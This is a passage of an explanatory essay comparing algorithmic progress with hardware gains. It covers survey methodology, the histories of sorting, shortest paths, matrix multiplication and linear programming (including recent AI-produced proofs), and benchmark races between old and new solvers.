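Measuring progress from a brute-force algorithm tends to raise the improvement rates, and 31% of families started with exponential complexity. One such family is choosing the order in which to multiply a chain of matrices. For 1,000 matrices, the number of possible orders has about 600 digits. Going from checking them all to using Hu and Shing's method is a gain of more than ten million-fold a year, even when spread over 79 years. Measured from Godbole's 1973 method to 2019, the family improved by 28% a year, slightly less than hardware.

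The enormous rates in the fast cluster mostly reflect a problem going from impossible to possible, so their exact size has little meaning. Nobody ever ran the brute-force method on 1,000 matrices, although there is a case for starting from it, since it is what a programmer would write without any research to draw on.

Textbooks may also overrepresent problems on which researchers made progress, and leave out those on which they made none. Textbook writers like to include problems with elegant solutions, and Liu points out that textbook problems are likely to be unusually well studied.

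The rates are also lower because Sherry and Thompson count a move from one exponential or factorial complexity to another as no improvement, since both methods would take impossibly long at the sizes they consider, such as a billion items. On small problems, though, such a move can matter a great deal. For example, if an algorithm needs 2ⁿ steps instead of 2²ⁿ, a budget of 2⁶⁰ steps, or about 10¹⁸, is enough for 60 items instead of 30. Some of the families in the slow cluster may therefore have made real progress.

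This rule also applies unevenly because it uses complexity class instead of running time. At a billion items, an improvement from n³ to n^2.5 steps counts as a gain of about 32,000-fold, but the better method would still take a million years at a billion steps a second. Memory is also a limit. Rome and colleagues found that 12% of families need memory that grows at least as fast as n², so a problem of size 64,000 already fills 32 gigabytes. For these families, the rates at a million or a billion items are largely theoretical.

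The survey compares worst-case running times, so it leaves out methods that are fast on most inputs but not all. Quicksort, a popular sorting method, usually needs only about n log n steps, but the survey counts it as no improvement over bubble sort because both can take about n² steps on an unlucky input. Practice can also differ greatly from the worst case in the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of places. All known exact algorithms for it take exponential time or longer in the worst case, but Li and colleagues cite an exact solution for 85,900 stops. That solution took 136 years of processor time and analysis tailored to that one case.

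Sherry and Thompson also leave out three other kinds of progress, which later studies from Thompson's group examined on nearly the same list of problems:

| Kind of progress | What the later study found |
|---|---|
| Parallel algorithms | Over half of the problems have one; typical speedups are 10 to 100 times on a personal computer and up to about a million times on a supercomputer |
| Lower memory use | Nearly 80% of 118 families never improved; the rest improved faster than the access speed of memory chips, which rose 3% a year |
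| Approximate answers | About a fifth of 118 problems have benefited; some gains are enormous |

Leaving out parallel algorithms makes sense for a measure of computation, since dividing work among processors does not reduce the total. Using less memory can speed up a program by letting it keep more data close to the processor, but such improvements are too rare to change the overall trend. They can also conflict with savings in time, and Rome and colleagues found that in 17% of families no single algorithm is best on both.

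Accepting approximate answers makes a bigger difference. For the travelling salesman problem, one method takes about n³ steps to find a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. Computer scientists know no exact polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem, but between a quarter and a third of those in the sample have a polynomial-time method if some error is allowed. However, Li and colleagues found no noticeable speedup from approximation for 85% to 90% of problems, whatever the problem size and error tolerance. Even if approximation moved all of the other 10% to 15% from behind hardware to ahead of it, the share of families ahead of hardware at a million items would rise from 30% to at most 45%.

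Dropping constant factors could also have inflated the gains, because a new algorithm with a better growth rate might need many more operations for each item. Only 11% of the papers give a full count of steps, so Sherry and Thompson worked out the counts from the published descriptions where they could. Counting sort, for example, has four loops that each run through the list, so it takes 4n steps instead of n. Sherry and Thompson were able to count the steps of the first and last algorithms in 65% of families, and including the constants left the gains nearly the same.

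The check is reassuring for those families, but the other 35% are probably the harder ones. More complicated algorithms have steps that are harder to count, and their constants are likely to be larger. Sherry and Thompson acknowledge this, citing the matrix multiplication methods that are fastest in theory, which to their knowledge no one had implemented. Counting steps also assumes that every step takes the same time, but on a real machine fetching a number from memory can take much longer than adding it.

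### How slow classical algorithms are

Algorithms for the typical textbook problem have improved slowly. At a million items, 70% of families improved more slowly than processors, and the median family improved by 15% a year, far below the 183% a year that Ho and colleagues estimate for language models. The method has biases in both directions, but none seems large enough to close that gap for the median family.

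The claim is false for a sizeable minority of problem families. The 14% in the fast cluster improved by more than 1,000% a year, well above the estimate for language models, and more families would outpace hardware at larger problem sizes. But these gains came from one or two discoveries per problem, and a family that has gone from exponential to polynomial complexity cannot make that jump again.

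The contrast with neural networks is sharper in the last decade of the survey than the long-run averages suggest. Ho and colleagues' estimate covers models from 2012 to 2023, while only 7% of classical families improved at all in the 2010s. Many of the others did not improve because earlier researchers had already found a method whose growth rate nobody can beat. A zero rate of improvement in such a family is a poor measure of how productive the research was, and users still benefit from the old gain every time they run the program.

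## Sorting, shortest paths, matrix multiplication and linear programming

Averages over 113 algorithm families don't show how unevenly each family improved, and they include every better formula as progress, even if nobody can run the algorithm behind it. Sorting, shortest paths, matrix multiplication and linear programming are among the best-studied problems in computer science, and their histories differ a lot in both respects.

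### Sorting

A comparison sort orders a list using only comparisons between pairs of items. John von Neumann described one such method, merge sort, in 1945, and a short proof shows that no comparison sort can have a lower complexity.

A list of n different items can start out in n! orders, where n! stands for n × (n − 1) × … × 2 × 1. Each comparison has two possible answers, so k comparisons can produce at most 2^k different series of answers. If two starting orders led to the same series, the program would rearrange both in the same way, and at least one would come out wrong. So 2^k must be at least n!, which means

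k ≥ log₂(n!).

Three cards can be in six orders. Two comparisons can distinguish only four, so sorting three cards sometimes takes a third comparison. A list of n items can be in n! orders, so sorting it takes at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case. For long lists, log₂(n!) is close to n log₂ n − 1.44n, so no comparison sort can do better than O(n log n) in the worst case.

| Items in the list | Proven minimum of comparisons | Merge sort, worst case | Comparing every pair |
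|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,530 | 8,977 | 499,500 |
| 1 million | 18.5 million | 19.0 million | 500 billion |

With a million items, merge sort makes about 26,000 times fewer comparisons than a method that checks every pair. Later methods could reduce merge sort's worst-case number of comparisons by at most 2.4%.

Researchers instead improved memory use, running time in practice and performance on partly sorted data. Tony Hoare's quicksort, from around 1960, typically makes more comparisons than merge sort, but it rearranges the list within the memory the list already occupies and often runs faster. Heapsort, which J. W. J. Williams published in 1964, guarantees O(n log n) steps with almost no extra memory. Tim Peters wrote Timsort for Python in 2002. It looks for stretches that are already in order, which are common in real data, and needs only n − 1 comparisons if the whole list is sorted.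 The minimum doesn't apply to counting sort, which uses each number as an address and never compares two items, but counting sort works only for whole numbers in a limited range.

AI has also contributed a little to sorting. In 2023 Google DeepMind used its AlphaDev system to search for faster ways of sorting a handful of items, a step that larger sorting programs repeat many times. AlphaDev builds short programs one machine instruction at a time. DeepMind reported speedups of up to 70% for very short lists, but only about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000 items. General-purpose processors have recently improved by 9% a year, a rate at which they gain 1.7% in about ten weeks.

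### Shortest paths

The single-source shortest-path problem is to find the shortest distance from one starting point to every other point in a network, such as a road map. The network has n points, called nodes, and m links between them, called edges. Each edge has a length of zero or more.

Edsger Dijkstra published the standard method in 1959. It keeps a tentative distance for every node, the length of the shortest route found so far. In each round, it picks the unsettled node with the smallest tentative distance, settles it by making that distance final, and checks whether going through it shortens the route to any neighbour. Suppose roads lead from home to the station (4 km), from home to the bakery (1 km), and from the bakery to the station (2 km). The algorithm settles the bakery first, lowers the station's distance from 4 km to 3 km, and then settles the station.

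The simplest program looks through all the nodes in every round, which takes about n² steps in total, or a trillion for a million nodes. A heap speeds this up by keeping the nodes partly sorted, so the program can find the nearest one quickly. With a binary heap, the algorithm takes O((m + n) log n) steps. In the 1980s Michael Fredman and Robert Tarjan invented the Fibonacci heap, in which lowering a node's distance takes only a constant number of steps on average. Each of the m edges can lower a distance once, and each of the n nodes leaves the heap once, so the total is O(m + n log n).

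For a million nodes and five million edges, this formula gives about 25 million steps (5 million plus 19.9 million). The gain over n² is about 40,000-fold, which is 46% a year from 1959 to 1987, when Fredman and Tarjan's journal paper appeared, but only 17% a year if averaged over the 66 years to 2025. The binary heap alone accounts for a factor of about 8,400.

The gain also depends on how dense the network is. If almost every pair of nodes has an edge, m is close to n², and just reading the edges takes about as long as Dijkstra's 1959 method, so later algorithms could not be much faster.

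Dijkstra's algorithm settles the nodes in order of their distance from the starting point, so it also sorts them. Because sorting takes at least n log n steps, researchers generally believed that shortest-path search did too. But finding the distances may not require sorting them. Gholami and Hajiaghayi (2026), in *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path and Minimum Cut, Almost*, give the example of a star, a network in which every other node connects only to the starting point. Finding the distances only requires reading the length of each edge, while putting them in order requires sorting an arbitrary list.

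In 2023 Ran Duan of Tsinghua University and colleagues used this difference to beat n log n on sparse undirected networks, where every edge works in both directions. *Breaking the Sorting Barrier for Directed Single-Source Shortest Paths* (Duan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that does the same for networks with one-way edges, in O(m log^(2/3) n) steps.

Duan and colleagues' method reduces the number of nodes that the program has to keep in order. Dijkstra's algorithm maintains a frontier, the set of nodes it has reached but not settled, and repeatedly selects the nearest one. The new method first runs k rounds of an older algorithm, Bellman–Ford, which updates distances along edges without ordering the nodes. This settles every node whose shortest path from the frontier passes through few unsettled nodes. The shortest path to any node still unsettled must pass through a frontier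 node that lies on the shortest paths to at least k nodes. The paper calls these frontier nodes pivots, and there is at most one for every k nodes that remain to be settled. The program then splits the pivots into groups by distance and repeats the process on each group.

At practical sizes the saving is small. The paper sets k to the cube root of log n, rounded down. If the logarithm has base 2, k is 2 for a million nodes and reaches 10 only at 2¹⁰⁰⁰ nodes, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The method also begins by replacing each node with a ring of nodes, one for each neighbour, so a network with five million edges could grow to ten million nodes before the search starts.

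Even without these overheads, the 2025 formula gives about 37 million steps for a million nodes and five million edges, compared with 25 million for the Fibonacci heap. The 2025 count is lower only if the network has fewer than about 3.1 edges per node. With two edges per node, it is 15 million steps, compared with 22 million for the Fibonacci heap.

Improvements soon followed. In *A Faster Directed Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm*, Duan, Mao and colleagues (2026) reduced the time needed to choose pivots. Their algorithm joins up the frontier with small local searches and splits the result into pieces of about k nodes, instead of working out which pivot each node depends on. In November 2026, Gholami and Hajiaghayi came close to the minimum running time for undirected networks with a randomised algorithm whose expected time is O(m + n log log log n). The triple logarithm grows so slowly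 that it is only 2.1 for a million nodes.

| Method | Formula | Million steps, 5 million edges | Million steps, 2 million edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra, looking through all nodes | n² | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Dijkstra with a binary heap | (m + n) log n | 120 | 60 |
| Dijkstra with a Fibonacci heap | m + n log n | 25 | 22 |
| Duan and colleagues, 2025 | m log^(2/3) n | 37 | 15 |
| Duan and colleagues, February 2026 | m √(log n) + √(mn log n log log n) | 43 | 22 |
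| Gholami and Hajiaghayi, undirected only | m + n log log log n | 7 | 4 |

The lower rows differ by less than the constants that the formulas leave out, so a programmer can't use them to choose a method. For example, the bound in the February 2026 result has an equivalent form that keeps only the larger of its two terms. For five million edges, this form gives 22 million steps instead of 43 million, which moves the same algorithm from above the Fibonacci heap's count to below it.

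### Matrix multiplication

Multiplying two n by n matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, because the product has n² entries and each is a sum of n products. For two 10,000 by 10,000 matrices, this is a trillion multiplications.

In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. *Notes on Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Chan, 2020) starts from this method because it also works on large matrices. A program can cut each n by n matrix into four blocks, treat the blocks like single numbers, and multiply them in the same way. Doubling n multiplies the work by seven. Since 7 is about 2^2.81, the total is about n^2.81 steps. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the lowest power of n that any method can approach.

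Each split in Strassen's method removes one of eight block multiplications, so it saves at most an eighth of the work. The method also requires more additions, 18 instead of four in its original form. Counting every operation, a single split saves work once n is above about 15. The practical threshold is higher because blocks have to move in and out of memory, but programmers do use the method.

Later methods lowered the exponent further by combining ever larger and more complicated identities. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd reached about 2.376 in 1990, and refinements of their approach had brought it to 2.371177 by 2026. For a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix, the formulas imply the following gains over n³:

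| Exponent | Date | Gain at n = 10,000, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| 2.807 | 1969 | 6 |
| 2.376 | 1990 | 310 |
| 2.371 | 2024–2026 | 330 |
| 2.25 | October 2026 | 1,000 |

The work between 1990 and 2024 therefore gained only about 4% at this size. Many researchers still hoped for an exponent of 2, the lowest conceivable value because any method has to write down n² entries. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) reported that the approach behind decades of records was nearing its limit.

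The next advance came from an AI model. In late September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the exponent is below 2.258, and on 2 October a proof that it is at most 9/4 (2.25). The October proof showed that suitable algorithms exist but did not construct one. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) extended the result from the complex numbers to every field (a number system in which division works) and showed that no recombination of the proof's ingredients could give a bound below 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) turned the proof into an explicit algorithm.

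The new approach starts from multiplying polynomials, which are expressions such as 3 + 2z + 5z². In Pass's version, a program has to multiply one polynomial A by many others, P₁, P₂ and so on. It instead multiplies A by the differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on, then shifts the results and adds them up. Almost everything cancels, leaving A × P₁ at the low powers of z and the last product at the high powers. The program can then recover the products in between, one at a time.

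The powers of z between the two ends are empty, and part of one more product fits into this gap. So c multiplications give c + 2 products, one of them partial, but the inputs become slightly longer. Inputs of length c/3 grow by a fraction 3/c, while the number of products grows by a fraction 2/c. For large c, the ratio of the increase in length to the increase in products is 3/2, and the rest of the construction multiplies this by another 3/2, which gives the exponent of 9/4. With c = 10 the exponent can't get below about 2.367, barely better than the old record, and with c = 100 the limit is about 2.26.

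Approaching even these limits requires repeating the trick many times, each in a separate variable, so the algorithm only works on enormous blocks. Pass calls it "galactic", the usual term for an algorithm that would be faster than the alternatives only on inputs too large ever to occur. The methods that led to the exponent of 2.37 are galactic too, so programs still use the ordinary method or Strassen's.

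On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no matrix multiplication algorithm can have an exponent below 9/4, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. The Lean proof checker, a program that verifies each logical step, confirmed this value. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes the argument as a proof by contradiction. If an algorithm had a lower exponent, it could be used to repeatedly shrink certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different, until they were smaller than a separately proven minimum. The proof also shows that, for every matrix size n, multiplication takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, which is 500 million for n = 10,000.

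For 10,000 by 10,000 matrices, the gain between 1969 and 2026 is 1,000-fold, or about 13% a year. For 1,000 by 1,000 matrices it is 178-fold, or just under 10% a year, and for a million by a million it is 32,000-fold, or 20% a year. All three rates are below the long-run growth in processor speed of a little over 30% a year. The annual rate depends even more on the period than on the size of the matrices. For n = 10,000, the formulas improved by about 0.1% a year from 1990 to 2024 and by about 75% a year from 2024 to 2026. They cannot improve again except by lowering the constants.

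None of this later progress is used in practice, and Maier does not expect the 2026 results to change practical computing. A usable method with an exponent close to the new one would also have greatly reduced the computation needed to train neural networks.

### Linear programming

Linear programming means finding the best value of a quantity, such as profit, under limits that are all simple sums. A bakery choosing how much bread and cake to make from limited flour, oven time and labour faces a linear program. The possible plans form a polyhedron, a shape with one dimension for each product and at most one flat side, or facet, for each limit. If the polyhedron has corners and a best plan exists, at least one best plan lies at a corner.

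George Dantzig's simplex method, from 1947, moves along the edges from corner to corner, usually towards better plans. It is fast in practice, but for many versions of it, mathematicians have built examples that take exponentially many steps. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that another algorithm, the ellipsoid method, always finishes in polynomial time. But programmers kept using the simplex method because the ellipsoid method was much slower on real problems.

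Huiberts explains a weakness of Khachiyan's guarantee in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* The bound on the running time depends on the number of quantities and limits, but also on the number of bits needed to write down the data. If the bakery measures its flour as 2.4837 kilograms instead of 2.5, the bound on the number of operations rises, even though the number of products and limits stays the same. Such an algorithm is called weakly polynomial. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of arithmetic operations is at most a polynomial in the number of quantities and limits alone.

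Mathematicians had looked for a strongly polynomial algorithm for decades, and Steve Smale included the question in his 1998 list of problems for the next century. OpenAI released one on 24 November 2026, again produced by an AI model. The improvement can't be expressed as a factor like those for sorting or matrices, because the old bound depends on the length of the numbers as well as the size of the problem. Its main value is the worst-case guarantee. Existing software solves very large linear programs, and a method with a better worst case could easily be slower on typical ones, as Khachiyan's was.

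On the same day, OpenAI released a negative result about the simplex method. Early in the history of linear programming, Warren Hirsch asked whether any two corners of a polyhedron with n facets in d dimensions are connected by a path of at most n − d edges. In 2010 Francisco Santos found a counterexample, in which the shortest path between two corners is about 5% longer than that. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which says that the number of edges needed is at most some polynomial in n and d, remained open. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls organising an open online collaboration in 2010 to prove or disprove it. OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture, and the proof was checked in Lean.

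If the shortest path between two corners can be longer than any polynomial, then a simplex method that moves only from corner to corner cannot run in polynomial time, however well it chooses its steps. The practical consequences are small, because the smallest shape in the construction has, by Huiberts's account, 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions, and real simplex programs don't stay exactly on the corners. For example, they shift the limits slightly, and earlier work by Huiberts and co-authors showed that a simplex method with such shifts runs in polynomial time.

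### Other algorithms found by AI models

The results on matrix multiplication and linear programming are part of a much larger set. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection made on 7 October, includes 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science produced by an unreleased OpenAI model. Some are new algorithms for problems whose best formulas had not improved for decades.

The standard exact method for computing the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, dates from 1965 and takes on the order of n log n steps for n samples. For a million samples, log₂ n is about 20, so even a method that took only n steps would be at most about 20 times faster, ignoring constant factors.

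The subset sum problem asks whether some of n given numbers add up to a target. A new algorithm has a bound of 2^(0.49n) steps, compared with about 2^(0.5n) for a method from 1974. With 100 numbers, this halves the number of steps, from about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ to 5.6 × 10¹⁴. It would not count as an improvement in Sherry and Thompson's survey, because both formulas are exponential.

The model also multiplies very long whole numbers in fewer than n log n steps. The n log n method it improves on, by David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven, is itself galactic, because its published form takes effect only for numbers with more than 2^(1729¹²) binary digits.

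Progress on these problems was fast once it began. In early October, *OpenAI Math Collection* listed quasi-polynomial algorithms, which are slower than any polynomial but far faster than exponential, for several kinds of game, including stochastic games, which involve chance. By 28 November, Kalai had reported a polynomial-time algorithm for stochastic games in which both players see everything. Liu found that 7% of families improved in the 2010s. A survey of the 2020s would probably find a much higher percentage, though a large share of the new algorithms may never run on a computer.

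### Distance from the proven minimum

For three of the four problems, it is possible to say how much better the formulas could still get.

| Task | Simplest method | Best formula | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort a million items | 500 billion | 19.0 million | 18.5 million |
| Find shortest paths in an undirected network with a million nodes and five million edges | 1 trillion | 7 million | 5 million |
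| Multiply two 10,000 by 10,000 matrices | 1 trillion | 1 billion | 500 million |

The minimum for shortest paths is the number of edges, since a program that skipped an edge could miss the best route. In all three cases the best formula is within a factor of two of the minimum, after gains of between 1,000-fold and 140,000-fold. But the table shows the work a real program does only for sorting. The best formulas for the other two problems leave out constants, which are enormous for matrix multiplication.

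Usable programs can therefore be much further from the minimum than the formulas are. Even ignoring its constants, Strassen's method needs about 340 times the minimum number of multiplications at n = 10,000. The lower bound does not rule out a practical algorithm that needs far fewer, and finding one would help users more than the reductions in the exponent over the last 35 years have.

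## Old and new programs raced on the same machine

Step formulas leave out much of what makes a program fast, such as constant factors, careful use of memory, and shortcuts that work on most inputs but not the worst ones. Researchers can include all of these by running an old program and a new one on the same computer and the same set of problems. The speedup is the geometric mean of the ratios of running times, as in the SPECint scores. To get the total speedup, they multiply this by the hardware gain, which they can measure by running an old program on both an old machine and a new one.

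The method needs old programs that still run. Linear programming solvers are good candidates because companies have sold them in numbered versions for decades. The same solvers handle mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs where some quantities, such as the number of ovens a bakery buys, have to be whole numbers.

A solver usually starts such a problem by ignoring the whole-number requirement. If the best plan has 3.5 ovens, it splits the problem into one with at most three ovens and one with at least four, and solves each the same way. It drops any subproblem, or node, that cannot beat the best whole-number plan so far. The number of nodes can grow exponentially. Solvers reduce it with heuristics, which find good plans early, and with cutting planes, extra limits that exclude fractional plans but no whole-number ones.

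Robert Bixby, who founded the companies behind two leading solvers, CPLEX and Gurobi, gives an example from supply-chain scheduling in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (2015). The 1997 version of CPLEX searched 489,870 nodes to solve the problem. The 2007 version added 215 cutting planes and searched 12 nodes, which does not count as an improvement under Sherry and Thompson's worst-case measure.

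### The 43-million-fold speedup

The best-known result of this kind comes from the 2010 report by the US president's science advisers. Sherry and Thompson quote its account of a production-planning model, a linear program described by the German mathematician Martin Grötschel. The model would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988, but in 2003 it took about a minute, which is about 43 million times faster. According to the full passage, reproduced in the forum thread *does progress in algorithms beat progress in hardware*, faster processors contributed a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of roughly 43,000.

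The numbers match a test that Bixby began in November 2002. In a lecture, Grötschel credits Bixby with much of the information and some of the slides. Bixby ran three versions of CPLEX on the same 2.0 GHz Pentium 4 computer, using a model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables.

| Version of CPLEX | Running time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1988) | 29.8 days | 1 |
| 5.0 (1997) | 1.5 hours | 480 |
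| 9.0 (2003) | 59.1 seconds | 43,500 |

The factor of 43,000 was therefore measured, but the figure of 82 years was almost certainly calculated by multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000. That calculation assumes that a 1988 computer could have held the model in memory and would have run it exactly 1,000 times more slowly.

Software for solving this one model doubled in speed about once a year for 15 years. Bixby says the algorithm was Dantzig's simplex method, so the gain came from better ways of carrying out an old idea. Comparing formulas for the number of steps an algorithm takes would not show any of this gain.

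The example is much weaker evidence about algorithms in general. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, thinks it was very likely chosen because its speedup was large. The model was also far bigger than the ones people were solving in 1988. Bixby (2022), in *Linear Programming*, recalls that at the end of the 1980s, commercial programs could take almost three hours on problems with about 1,500 constraints, if they solved them at all. The production-planning model had nearly 270 times as many constraints. The starting point is therefore a computation that nobody would have attempted, like checking every order of multiplying 1,000 matrices.

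The claim spread despite these limits. The Computing Community Consortium's *Software Progress Beats Moore's Law* (2011) quotes the computer scientist Edward Lazowska as saying that better algorithms make the gains of Moore's law "look trivial", though he added that progress is harder to measure on non-numerical tasks.

### Bixby's wider tests

Bixby also measured progress on large collections of models and found smaller gains for linear programming. From 1988 to 2004, software became about 3,300 times faster (66% a year) and machines about 1,600 times faster (59% a year), according to *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012). The gain on the production-planning model was 13 times the average gain.

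The rate also depends on the period. Bixby found no significant improvement in the algorithms between 2004 and about 2015, then a roughly threefold gain on large models by 2022. Even if that gain applied to models of every size, the average improvement from 1988 to 2022 would be only 31% a year.

For mixed-integer programs, Bixby ran twelve versions of CPLEX, released between 1991 and 2007, on nearly 1,900 models from industry and universities. He used identical machines and stopped any run that reached 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours. He compared each version with the next and multiplied the eleven gains together, which gave a total speedup of more than 29,000 times, or 90% a year. The largest single gain, about tenfold, came in 1998. Bixby explains that CPLEX then adopted many ideas from 30 years of published theory that commercial solvers had ignored. The 1998 gain therefore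 shows when CPLEX began using these ideas, which researchers had developed over decades.

The factor of 29,000 combines speedups measured on different sets of models, because each comparison included only models that at least one of the two versions could solve. It is therefore not an average speedup on any fixed set. With a time limit of 30,000 seconds (about eight hours), an average speedup of 29,000 on one set would require the typical model to go from the full limit to about one second.

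*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) cites a study by Andrea Lodi that compared the 1991 and 2007 versions directly on 1,734 models. The mean speedup was much smaller, at 68 times, or 30% a year. This is probably too low, because the 1991 version solved only 15% of the models within the time limit and nobody knows how long the others would have taken. The chained figure may be too high, because it combines gains measured on different models. The typical gain is therefore uncertain.

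In 2015 Bixby multiplied the chained CPLEX gain by a further 38.6 for Gurobi's gains since 2009, and estimated that 2015 software on a 1991 machine would be about 400 times faster than 1991 software on a 2015 machine. With Lodi's figure in place of the chained one, the two combinations would be about equally fast.

Hernandez and Brown point out that Bixby had an incentive to show large gains because he ran a company that sold solvers. They also note that early versions hit the time limit more often, which makes them look faster than they were and so understates the gains.

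### Solvers from 2001 to 2020

Koch and colleagues ran programs from around 2001 and around 2020 on the same eight-core PC. For each problem, they compared the fastest old program with the fastest new one. They calculated speedups only for problems that both generations solved within 24 hours, and left out problems too quick to time properly.

| Source of the gain | Problems solved by both | Factor over about 20 years | Gain per year |
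|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming software | 56 of 60 | 9 | 12% |
| Mixed-integer software | 105 of 339 | 50 | 22% |
| Hardware | – | 20 | 16% |

The total speedup was therefore about 180-fold for linear programs and 1,000-fold for mixed-integer programs. Software improved more slowly than hardware for linear programs and faster for mixed-integer programs. Both software rates are far below the estimate for language models.

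To measure the hardware gain, Koch and colleagues ran an old version of CPLEX on a Pentium III from around 2001 and on the new PC. The new PC was 16 to 47 times faster across 33 linear programs, and 21 times faster on average. In a second test, on a different type of problem, the average speedup was 20, but it was only half that when the PC's other cores were busy. Even the hardware gain is therefore uncertain by a factor of about two.

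The combined gains varied much more. On nine selected mixed-integer problems, the new software on the new PC was between 33 and 43,725 times as fast as the old software on the Pentium III. On the problem with the largest gain, the new software searched one node instead of 28,354.

Some of the measured software gain also depends on newer hardware. The new programs could use all eight cores, while the old ones mostly used one. Koch and colleagues treat the resulting speedup as algorithmic, although a count of FLOP would not show it.

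### Problems that the old programs never finish

The factor of 50 leaves out the problems on which the new programs improved most. In MIPLIB 2017, a standard collection of 240 problems, 149 were too hard for any of the old programs to solve within a day, even on the new PC. The new programs solved these in 104 seconds on average. That makes the average speedup on these problems at least 830, and it could be much larger, because the old programs might have needed far more than a day.

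One way to include such problems is to pretend that the old program finished exactly at the time limit. Another is to add a penalty by counting each failure as ten or a hundred times the limit. Koch and colleagues show how much these choices change the apparent speedup on MIPLIB 2017:

| An unsolved problem counts as | 1-hour limit | 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| The time limit | 37 | 335 |
| 10 times the limit | 226 | 1,647 |
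| 100 times the limit | 1,374 | 8,125 |

The programs and problems are the same in every cell, so an analyst could report almost any speedup by choosing the limit and the penalty. Koch and colleagues instead report the speedup on problems that both generations solved, and separately count the problems that only the new programs solved.

Giving the old programs 24 hours instead of two let them solve only 14 more problems. A computer twelve times as fast would have had much the same effect. The hardest problems required better algorithms, because the old programs could not have solved them at any plausible hardware speed.

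Even the starting year can be hard to choose. In 2008 no solver could solve one linear program with 29 million variables. In 2009 CPLEX solved it in 139 days, and newer solvers on a much larger machine later took 16.5 hours. That is a speedup of about 200 in roughly ten years, but the speedup since 2008 has no finite value because there is no solution time from that year to compare against.

### A contest between software and hardware

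In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran old programs on new computers and new programs on computers two decades older. The programs solve the satisfiability problem, or SAT, which is the problem of deciding whether a set of logical rules can all be true at once. For example, a host might want to invite Ann or Ben, but not both Ben and Cara, and Cara only if Ann comes. Modern solvers try out choices, and when they reach a contradiction, they record a new rule that stops them from repeating the mistake.

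One team was three programs from 2016 to 2019 running on a 1999 computer, and the other was three programs from 1996 to 2003 running on a computer bought in 2019. Each program had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average number solved, including for the two combinations that were not in the contest: old programs on the old computer and new programs on the new one.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
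|---|---|---|
| Programs from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Programs from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

The new programs on the old computer solved 94 problems, while the old programs on the new computer solved 80. But if the best program in each group is used for each problem, both groups solve 124. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware, which seems fair for this set of problems.

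Newer software alone added 41 solved problems, newer hardware alone added 27, and the two together added 138. About half of the improvement appeared only when both changed, partly because some problems need a larger speedup than either change provides. The new programs may also be better suited to modern chips. MapleSat19 solved the most problems on the new computer but the fewest of the new programs on the old one, and Fichte and colleagues suspect that tuning to modern hardware contributed. The 1996 program Grasp solved only three more problems on the new computer than on the old one, 76 compared with 73.

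Some of the contest's rules favored hardware and others favored software. Fichte and colleagues left out three other old programs, the best of which solved fewer than 20 problems even on the 2019 computer. Including them would have made software look much more important. But they also helped the team with the old hardware by rejecting many recent competition problems as too large for the old computer and by limiting each program to 512 megabytes of memory.

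### Six fields and chess

Grace reviewed evidence on SAT, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research (which includes linear programming) and machine learning. She estimated that overall, gains from algorithms had been roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. *Trends in algorithmic progress*, a summary of the review by the research group AI Impacts, gives this range with "low confidence".

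The range presumably compares numbers of doublings (a factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings). On that scale, the software gain in Koch and colleagues' study was 73% of the hardware gain for linear programs and 131% for mixed-integer programs. It was 110% in Bixby's figures for linear programs from 1988 to 2004, and about 155% for the production-planning model.

Grace's data on SAT show how much measured progress depends on the choice of problems. She compared the best times for 189 problems used in two consecutive competitions between 2007 and 2011. Solving times fell by about 19% a year overall, by 24% for problems that had at first taken more than 100 seconds, and by 9% for those that had taken less than one second. The time for one of the problems that the researcher João Marques-Silva picked to illustrate rapid progress fell much faster, from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.01 seconds in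 2001, on unspecified hardware. Grace gives more weight to problems chosen before anyone knew how much programs would improve on them.

The evidence from other fields is harder to interpret. In physics simulations, software contributed about as much as hardware, but the examples came from a report that argued for funding such simulations. The largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year, but the processor time spent on the records also rose about ten-thousandfold.

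Chess programs are rated on the Elo scale, where a player with a 200-point lead should score about 76% against the weaker player. The best programs gained about 50 points a year over four decades. Separating the effects of better software and faster hardware requires changing one at a time, which rating lists do not always do. In 2008 one list moved to faster computers just as a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead, so both changes contributed to the jump in its ratings. Another list rated programs on equivalent hardware, and it placed Rybka 1.1, the leader in 2006, about 200 points below the later Rybka 4.1.

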